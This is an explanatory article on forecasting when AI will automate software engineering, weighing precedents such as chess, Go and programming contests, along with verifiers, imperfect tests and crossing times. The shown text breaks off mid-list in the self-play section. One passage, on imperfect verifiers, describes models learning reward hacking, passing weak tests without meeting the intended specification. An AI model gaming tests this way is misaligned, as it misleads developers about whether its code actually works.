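# Which past AI milestones are valid reference classes for forecasting automated software engineering

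## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. AI systems now do a large part of it, and several research groups publish forecasts of when they will be able to do the rest. Many of these forecasts use precedent. AI has already overtaken people at chess, Go and programming contests, and a forecaster can look up how long each took and assume software engineering will take about as long.

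The forecast date depends heavily on which precedent is used. Chess programs began to beat ordinary tournament players in the late 1960s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, roughly thirty years later. Progress was much faster in programming contests, in which people race to write short programs that solve set puzzles. AI reached the level of an average contestant in 2022 and outscored the best human team at the university world finals in 2025. If, hypothetically, AI matched an ordinary professional software engineer at the start of 2026, it would match the best engineers in about 2056 at the pace of chess, or in about 2029 at the pace of programming contests.

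The arithmetic doesn't favor either date. The forecaster has to decide which past cases count and which event to forecast, since people who forecast "automated software engineering" have quite different events in mind.

### Forecasting from past cases

The method behind this arithmetic is reference class forecasting, which predicts how a case will turn out from the outcomes of past cases that the forecaster judges similar. Those past cases are the reference class. The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American military's research agency. They separated singular information, which concerns the case itself (a new novel's author, style and plot), from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out (the sales of other novels). People rely mostly on singular information even when they have little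 of it, and one result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 65%, and someone who goes through the plan step by step rarely notices how high the combined risk is. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long such projects usually last. They called this the external approach, which later became known as the outside view. Reasoning from the details of the case became known as the inside view.

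*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

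The outside view need not replace the inside view entirely. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure the forecaster picks a class, works out the spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

corrected forecast = class average + c × (first estimate − class average)

Here c is 0 if intuitive estimates carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The middle of the curriculum team's guesses is 24 months, and the middle of the expert's range is 102 months. If c is 0.2, the corrected forecast for teams that finish at all is about 86 months, a little over seven years.

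Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a practical method for budgeting building projects. Rail projects had overrun their cost estimates by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%, with no improvement across seventy years of data. For Britain's transport department, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi assembled reference classes of completed projects, including 172 road projects. About 80% of the road projects had overrun by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of going over budget adds 32% to the estimate. For a rail project, the same risk means adding 57%. In 2004 consultants applied the rail figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters expected to spend about £320 million, including contingency. Adding 57% to the base cost of £255 million gave an estimate of £400 million.

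This works because Britain and its neighbors have built many roads and railways. Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases can fail to predict an unprecedented outcome, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Even for infrastructure, identifying the right class "involves both art and science" (*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, 2013).

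### Every case belongs to many classes

Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that it can be hard to choose a reference class. A publisher forecasting a book's sales can look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class has the most data, but its books may be too different from the new one. The author's own books are the natural comparison, but the new book may well be unlike anything the author has done before.

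Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect all the main accounts of probability, including the one on which a probability is a personal degree of belief. It was usually thought to affect only the account that defines probability as a frequency. A forecaster who offers "40% by 2030" only as a report of their own confidence therefore still faces the problem, because that confidence came from some comparison, and a different comparison would have produced a different number.

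Automated software engineering belongs to many classes. It is a contest between people and machines, like chess, and the mechanization of a paid occupation, like telephone switching. Forecasters of advanced AI have used even wider classes. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* mentions ambitious technologies in general and notable mathematical conjectures. Each class has its own typical waiting time.

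According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A lender with a million borrowers can discover that it grouped them badly, but software engineering will be automated at most once, so forecasters can't test their choice of reference class in the same way.

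Kahneman and Tversky called some questions "essentially unique" because hardly any distributional information exists for them. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and the date of automated software engineering looks similar. Their partial remedy for some hard cases was to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two different technologies may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are, because overruns reflect how realistic planners tend to be. The equivalent for AI is to compare crossing times instead of dates. A crossing time is the number of years AI takes to go from the level of an ordinary competitor in a domain to that of the best human, which was thirty years in chess. It is much less clear whether crossing times reflect something that different domains have in common, as overruns do for planners.

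Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has complained that much of what people call "the outside view" involves no reference class. They use the phrase for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several guesses or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His rough guess was that a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the phrase gives hunches undeserved credibility, because the research supporting the outside view tested forecasts from real classes of similar cases. Kokotajlo would drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and have forecasters name the method they are using, such as reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference or intuition. He lists analogy separately, as a method like reference class forecasting but with fewer cases and looser similarity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that a forecaster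 is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Others objected that speakers usually make clear what they mean, and that people who give up outside views may fall back on something worse.

Kokotajlo's vocabulary is useful here even to readers who reject the ban. Flyvbjerg had a reference class of 172 roads, while a forecaster of automated software engineering has perhaps half a dozen domains in which AI has gone from ordinary to best. Most of those domains also share a feature that much software work lacks. Most of these comparisons are therefore better called analogies, and each needs an argument for why its pace should carry over.

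### Specifications and verifiers

The shared feature is a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an output is correct. A specification states what a program, proof or move must achieve to be correct.

In chess, the specification fits in a rulebook, and a short program can apply the rules to any finished game and report who won. The rules are therefore a perfect verifier of a game's result, meaning one that never accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one. They are not a perfect verifier of a single move, whose merit may show only much later. Having a perfect verifier of the result suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns reward, often from a verifier. A chess program can play itself millions of times with winning as the reward, and no person needs to look at a single game.

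Suppose the owner of a physiotherapy clinic wants a website where patients can book appointments "without any fuss". A programmer can write a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. The tests might check that two patients can't get the same slot and that a canceled slot becomes free again. A site can pass every test and still let one patient reserve every Monday morning for months, which the owner never thought to rule out. A good site might fail the same tests because its button reads "Reserve" instead of "Book". Much of the specification doesn't exist until the owner sees a draft and dislikes it. If a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on tests like these, the model is rewarded for any site that passes, including one the owner would reject.

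### Three events under one name

A target event is the outcome being forecast, stated precisely enough to tell whether it has happened. "AI automates software engineering" is not precise enough, because it can refer to at least three events that could happen years apart.

The narrowest forecasting target is expert-level performance on well-specified coding tasks. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes one version: an AI that can carry out a wide variety of software projects that each take a person about a month, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed, given clear instructions, tests and other dependable feedback. It treats this as a stage on the way to the "superhuman coder", an AI that does every coding task in AI research far faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer, and estimates the gap between the two in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

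Part of that distance is the clinic's problem, in which the AI must work without tests and from a vague description. Lifland's median estimate for this part was 6 months, with an 80% range from under a month to nearly four years. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and that of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was about 18. The other parts cover very large codebases, several interlocking projects, the particular work of AI companies, cost and speed, and whatever the forecasters had failed to think of. Together, the medians put the superhuman coder about two years after well-specified tasks for Lifland, under a year and a half for Jurkovic and about five years for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic admit that most of these figures rest on much weaker data than the trend in task length does, and the wide spread is consistent with that. All three forecasts have success on well-specified tasks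 coming first, with a good deal of work remaining after it.

The second event is the Automated Coder. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone doesn't require any actual layoffs, and engineers may still be useful when it arrives. But for a company to prefer the layoffs, AI must be able to handle every kind of coding work the company needs, including vague requests, because no engineers would remain to do the rest.

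Some forecasts use milestones similar to the Automated Coder but defined differently. The superhuman coder is somewhat more demanding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Its November dates and the group's earlier dates for the Automated Coder therefore refer to different events. Forecasters who use the same definition can still disagree. In April 2025 the overall medians for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, although FutureSearch had adopted and endorsed one of the same forecasting methods, as *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains.

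The third event is the replacement of most paid software engineers across the economy, which depends on more than AI capability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers an AI that could do the great majority of remote white-collar work, and notes that there might not be enough computing power to automate all of those jobs at once. It tentatively estimates that more than a quarter of such work in America could be automated if companies used their AI capacity for it and regulation did not prevent it. Employers also have to trust the systems and reorganize around them, and cheaper software may raise demand enough to keep many engineers employed. These conditions suggest that the third event will come later than the Automated Coder, possibly much later. But it could come first, because much paid programming is more routine than the work at a leading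 AI company, and firms could hand it over earlier.

### Why the share of code is a different measure

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. This share is easy to count, but a high share does not mean that any of the three events has happened. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that writing and does it instantly. The engineers save 27% of their hours, so the same work goes 1/0.73, or about 1.4, times as fast. Most of the remaining hours go to working out what to build, checking it and finding out why it broke. Such a company could report that AI writes 90% of its code while still depending heavily on its engineers.

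The speed-up of the whole job is a better guide to the Automated Coder than the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the speed-up in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding at the leading companies about 2 times as fast, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times. By the arithmetic of the last paragraph, a twentyfold speed-up leaves people with one hour in twenty of the original work. The present figure is uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound, from an experiment by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. A survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, which Kokotajlo and the others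 think is probably an overestimate.

The Automated Coder is the most useful target event of the three. Well-specified tasks leave out too much of the job, and the replacement of most engineers depends on prices, law and the supply of chips as much as on what AI can do. But whether the Automated Coder has arrived depends on what a company would choose, and the evidence for that is inside the company. METR had unusually good access when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outside tests are becoming a weaker substitute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,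 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The Automated Coder could therefore arrive some time before anyone outside the company could show that it had.

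## What makes one domain's progress a guide to another's

Fast progress in one domain is evidence about another only if the two share whatever made it fast. In chess, programming contests and formal proof, a program can check the result, and many researchers think this is a large part of why AI became so good at them. Whether those precedents apply to software engineering depends on how automatic checking speeds progress and how much it still helps when the checks are poor.

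### Two ways a verifier helps

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that easy checking helps in two ways. The developer can use the check to train and select models, and the model can use it to test its own work while it runs.

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* how automatic grading helps developers. They train a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, by reinforcement learning on many attempts at set problems. If people grade the attempts, the company's grading budget limits how many the model gets, and hard problems need expensive graders. With automatic grading, the amount of training depends mainly on computing power. Developers can also use the score to guide their own work, for example by keeping whichever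 training method raises it.

At run time, a model can write a set of tests and improve its program against them until its budget runs out. Models often make poor decisions without noticing, but a failing test exposes the mistake and the model can try again. Greenblatt set AI to work this way on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was of low quality. He expects this error correction to make progress accelerate. If a model can keep finding and repairing its mistakes, a longer task is no obstacle in principle, and beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before.

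Often the developer has a check that the model lacks. In contest mathematics, an example from Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability*, the developer holds the answer key and can grade any number of attempts, but for a model facing a new problem without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as deriving one. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers: tasks the AI can easily check for itself, tasks only the developer can readily check, and tasks that are harder for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first tier and the second than between the second and the third, and he estimated that the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify tasks that need few new ideas was around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. These are one researcher's judgments, formed with the models of early 2026. If he is right, domains where the AI could check its own work are better precedents for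 easy-to-verify coding than domains where only the developer could.

A model can partly check its own code by writing tests, but those tests can be wrong too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) collects evidence on patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. In one experiment, 22% of one model's first patches that had passed AI-generated tests failed a hidden evaluation, as did 33% of another model's. In a second experiment, a filter made of generated tests discarded four-fifths of the patches that the benchmark accepted, and fewer than half of the patches it kept were good.

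Kim points out that a task with only a weak check may contain parts with strong ones. A program can't test whether the clinic's website meets the requirement "without any fuss", but it can test whether two patients ever get the same slot. An AI that divides the work well can use the test-and-fix loop on the booking logic and needs the owner to check only the rest.

### The verifier's law and the replies to it

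Forecasters have been wrong before about why measurable tasks suit computers. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would be productive where the criteria for success were quantifiable and easy to evaluate, because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. Language models do many tasks for which nobody has written the rules. Erdil thinks that, to the extent that clear specifications matter, they do so for other reasons, such as making reinforcement learning easier.

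In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei named the newer version "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In the ideal task, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, described the same thing in terms of practice, for which the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and have each one scored automatically.

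The law ranks tasks by verifiability but doesn't predict when AI will master them, which a forecaster needs to know. Chess results could be verified perfectly from the start, yet AI still took about thirty years to cross the range of human skill, ten times as long as in programming contests. Verifiability can't explain that difference, much of which is presumably due to computing power and better training methods.

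Alperen Keles made a similar claim in *Verifiability is the Limit*, then qualified it in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet* (2025). His counterexample is splitting a number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it is, so a model learns nothing from its failures. In chess or programming, a model can compare two attempts and learn from the difference. Keles concludes that the real limit is "verifiable progress". This partly overlaps with Wei's fifth property, but Keles treats verifiable progress as necessary for any learning. For example, a test suite that shows a program passing seven tests out of ten is more useful for training than one that reports only failure.

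Keles also doubts that being able to check software settles what to build. A proof checker can be perfect while the theorem is the wrong one to prove about the system, and two people writing tests for the same system would write different ones. This weakens one of Wei's examples, a site like Instagram, which Wei says takes a team years to build but any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can tell whether a photo loads, but finding out whether the site leaks private messages or can serve a million people at once takes specialists and special equipment. Keles had noticed in early 2025 that games people generated with AI did not raise such questions, because they typically ran on one server, stored nothing permanently and left out features that would have caused networking or performance problems.

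The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes the opposite objection, that a task can look unverifiable only because models are still bad at it. It compares how well 12 models, released over three years, reproduced a published experiment in which two programs debate what an image shows. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded on whether the whole reproduction was correct, but scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The post argues that the 2023 attempts were so far off that a verifier could hardly have told better from worse. A forecaster who sees no progress on hard-to-check work may therefore be missing improvements that pass/fail grading hides. The example is less persuasive for the hardest work, because good judgment about what to build next can't be broken down into a list of requirements the way a published experiment can.

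Training on checkable tasks may also improve a model at everything else. Toner treats this as one of two open questions that the speed of AI progress depends on. The other is how many new domains developers learn to grade automatically. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on small models that changed only the source of the training problems and the kind of reward. Training one model on mathematics with a verifier raised its score on a programming benchmark from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. Its win rate on a benchmark of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. A copy trained on conversation, with a second model predicting which answers people would prefer, reached 61.2% on the conversation benchmark and did about as well on programming as the model trained on mathematics. A model trained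 against a verifier on 46 times as many problems reached only 30.3% in conversation.

The skills transferred only partly, and more verifiable practice did not close the gap. Commercial models are far larger and conversation differs from software design, so a forecaster can learn little about the Automated Coder from the percentages. But they are evidence against assuming that AI will improve as fast at vague work as at checkable work.

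### What an imperfect verifier costs

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a bad test from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The existing test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 AI-written patches that would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues then wrote stronger tests for a whole benchmark of such tasks. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%.

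The damage from such tests depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and retries until something passes. The tests pass every right answer, and wrongly pass a bad one with probability f. Each attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

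p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Perfect tests (f = 0) | Tests pass 1 bad answer in 100 (f = 0.01) | Tests pass 1 bad answer in 10 (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 67% | 17% |

If the tests pass 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1), they do little harm on a task that the model gets right half the time (p = 0.5). On a task it gets right one time in fifty (p = 0.02), five out of six accepted answers are wrong. Retrying until an answer passes doesn't help, because an answer passes after eight or nine attempts on average, while a right answer takes fifty. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the tests can pass at most one wrong answer in nine when p is 0.5, but only about one in 440 when p is 0.02.

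Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general formula that also covers a fixed number of attempts and tests that reject some right answers. As attempts increase, the success rate rises towards a ceiling set by the verifier. Real attempts at the same problem also tend to fail together. One model had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across the 128 problems in a mathematics benchmark. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

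The value of f, the share of wrong answers that pass the tests, also varies with the strength of the model. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers passed, presumably because those answers were closer to being right. Weaker models still do worse overall. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that a larger share of weaker models' passing answers were wrong. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, however often they retried.

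In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts regraded mathematics solutions that an automatic check had accepted. They judged 28% wrong where the model had needed two attempts to get a solution accepted. As the formula predicts, the share rose with the number of attempts, to 35% for three or four and 49% for five to eight.

Test quality therefore matters most on hard tasks, but Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in a more difficult benchmark as in an easier one. This affects the last part of a crossing, from good to best, which consists of hard tasks. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so a developer can prove more hard theorems by making more attempts. With an ordinary test suite, many of the extra attempts produce wrong answers that pass, and a model trained on them may learn reward hacking, which means satisfying the verifier without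 doing what the specification intended. Crossing times from domains with perfect verifiers are thus likely to be too short for software.

### Whether progress has sped up

If verifiers speed progress, the trend should have steepened from late 2024, when developers began training reasoning models heavily against them. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for this change in four measures: its own index of general capability, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

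Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only and scored its predictions, mainly by their error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test of a forecasting method than checking how well it fits past data, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit the past.

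On three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The analysis used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line there means that time horizons double at regular intervals. The conclusion held across four ways of preparing the data, but several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

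WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The result also fits Greenblatt's second tier, since a program can score the answers but the model has little chance to test and fix its own work. However, there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed.

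Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and companies have explicitly aimed for improvement. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check, but no measure in the analysis covers such work. Training against verifiers and letting models think for longer arrived together, so the timing can't separate their effects.

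Other domains suggest that AI can be much less capable in one domain than in another yet improve about as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at a hypothetical doubling time of four months. In self-driving, METR found only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. A forecaster who applied that pace to coding would predict a far later date for automated software engineering.

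### Selection among milestones

Self-driving seldom appears in lists of AI achievements because it isn't finished. People forget the milestones where progress stalled, which biases any average of crossing times downwards.

Suppose AI reached ordinary human level in ten domains in 2016, and that the crossings will take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years. By 2026 five have finished, with an average crossing time of 6 years, but the average for all ten is 11. A forecaster who uses only the finished domains will underestimate the average by almost half, even with correct data on each one, because the slow cases are missing. It is better to keep the unfinished domains in the class and record each as taking "more than ten years".

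Verifiability also limits which domains supply precedents. Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade are quick to check, scalable and objective, and that benchmarks without these traits would struggle to become popular. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews similar criticism that benchmark culture favors explicit, formal and quantitative evaluation. A forecaster who collects precedents from well-known benchmarks will therefore leave out many of the domains most like vague software work.

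One remedy is to use a list of milestones written before the results were known. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores the milestones from a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when AI would reach each one. AI wrote a passable high school history essay in 2023, as predicted, and explained its own moves in a computer game four years earlier than predicted. When the magazine compiled the table, AI had not yet written a best-selling novel or a song that reached the US Top 40. Because such a list includes the failures, it can correct a forecaster's impression of the pace. It can't replace the crossing times, since it doesn't show how long AI took to go from ordinary to the best human performance.

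### Questions to ask of each domain

Comparing crossing times makes sense only for work that AI already does at some basic level. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for such tasks, but a poor one for tasks AI can't do at all. A domain is a good guide to the Automated Coder to the extent that the following questions have the same answers for that domain as for coding at a leading AI company.

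1. How complete is the specification before work starts? It was complete for chess and far from complete for the clinic's website.
2. How often is the verifier wrong, what does a check cost, and how long does it take? It also matters whether the model can run the check itself. Greenblatt notes that machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive experiments or a good deal of taste and judgment. Building a well-specified internal tool comes much closer to an easy-to-verify task.
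3. Can developers produce practice without limit? Board games allow it, through self-play against copies of the model. Software projects need somebody, or some model, to create each task and its tests, and Greenblatt says it is not easy to verify that such training tasks are sound.
4. How large is a task, and how much must one know about its surroundings? Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that the tests people use as proxies for real work are easy to score precisely because they are constrained and need little context. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam while lacking the memory and reliable reasoning that practicing law requires.
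5. Does the finishing line match the target event? Outscoring the best human team in a contest is a different achievement from the Automated Coder.
6. How much money and computing power went into the crossing? Toner points out that coding is lucrative and that AI companies have plenty of expertise in it, so they had good reasons to push there. A crossing by a small research team on old hardware may be a poor guide to what happens when the whole industry is trying.
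7. Did the domain get onto the list because AI succeeded at it? If so, the forecaster should look for similar domains that AI entered at about the same time and has not finished.

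## Chess, Go and video games

Forecasters often look to games first because few other fields have such long and exact records of AI overtaking people. Testers have rated chess programs for decades on a scale that allows rough comparisons between machines from 1984 and 2020.

### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, designed the scale for human chess players. Every player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result when they meet. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

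E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.64, which rises to 0.76 at 200 points and 0.91 at 400. After each game the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond. If K is 20, the player who is 100 points ahead gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss.

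Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. A rating of 2,000 in Go has no relation to 2,000 in chess, and the ratings of engines that mostly play one another can drift away from the human scale. The formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C, but this has since failed to hold for some Go programs.

Steady Elo gains can hide very fast growth in computation. Katja Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that when a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially but its rating grows only linearly.

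### Chess

By 1957 a machine probably played at a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), although the sources for early ratings are poor. Grace found that the best programs gained about fifty points a year over four decades. In 1988 Deep Thought, built by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue.

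*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the system was improved between its two matches against Kasparov. Deep Blue lost the first match 4–2 in February 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of special chess chips, but spent most of the next year on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, and some of the new ones addressed weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, examining an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

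Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov is usually treated as the point when computers surpassed humans at chess, but six games are too few to show that Deep Blue was the better player overall. A program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list first passed the human record in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902, compared with Kasparov's 2,851. On that basis, AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, though its *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman chess to 1997.

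A crossing time starts later, when a program reaches the level of an average player, rated about 1,500. At fifty points a year, a program needs 27 years to get from there to 2,851. Starting from the late 1960s, that gives the mid-1990s, close to the date of the match. If the rating list sets the endpoint instead of the match, the crossing took nearly forty years.

The leading program's rating rose at a similar rate before and after it reached the human record of 2,882 in 2006. The list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year from then until 2006, and by about 47 a year after that, to 3,558 in July 2020. AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, was worth about four years, and it came when the testers switched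 to faster hardware just as a much stronger engine arrived. Under the Elo formula, a human at the record rating would score about 2% against the 2020 leader.

Grace's data are consistent with faster hardware supplying about half of the gains, though the estimates are noisy. A later experiment with the engine Stockfish, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, put the share at 30–50%. Chess progress therefore took thirty years partly because of how quickly chips improved. If computing power doubled every two years, it doubled fifteen times in that period. A field whose computing power doubles every six months would reach fifteen doublings in seven and a half years. To match the total gains in that time, software would also have to improve faster, which is plausible for a rich industry but not guaranteed.

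### Go

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that hand-written rules for judging positions worked well in chess but failed in Go, where programs had to learn the knowledge from games. Go programs were weak for decades. In a yearly challenge that ran until 2000, the best programs played teenage trainees and received a large handicap in the form of free stones at the start. The handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but didn't change over another three years. Grace estimated the long-run pace at about one stone a year. Individuals, pairs and university teams wrote most of the programs.

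AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, in March 2016. It learned first from human games and then by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, started from random play and trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

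*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports Elo ratings of 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. That is a gain of 2,041 points in two years, about as many as chess programs gained in forty. The best human player, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700, according to Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. At a gap of nearly 1,500 points, Ke would win about one game in 5,000, if the Elo formula holds for gaps that large.

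*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Three games are weak evidence, but a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke, which corresponds to a gap of about 363 Elo points. The later version was therefore stronger than any human unless the earlier one was at least 363 points weaker than Ke. Programs had passed human beginners before 1987, so crossing the whole range took over thirty years. The crossing from strong amateur to best human was much shorter. The program Zen was rising through the dan grades, which strong amateurs hold, from about 2009, eight years before the Ke match.

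### Self-play

Self-play means that a program learns from games against itself. DeepMind later generalized AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the loop:

1. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ starts out random. For any position it outputs **p**, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
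2. To choose a move, the program simulates continuations of the game. It favors moves that it has rarely tried, that **p** makes likely and that lead to positions with a high v. The search yields a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which tends to be better than **p** because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
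4. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

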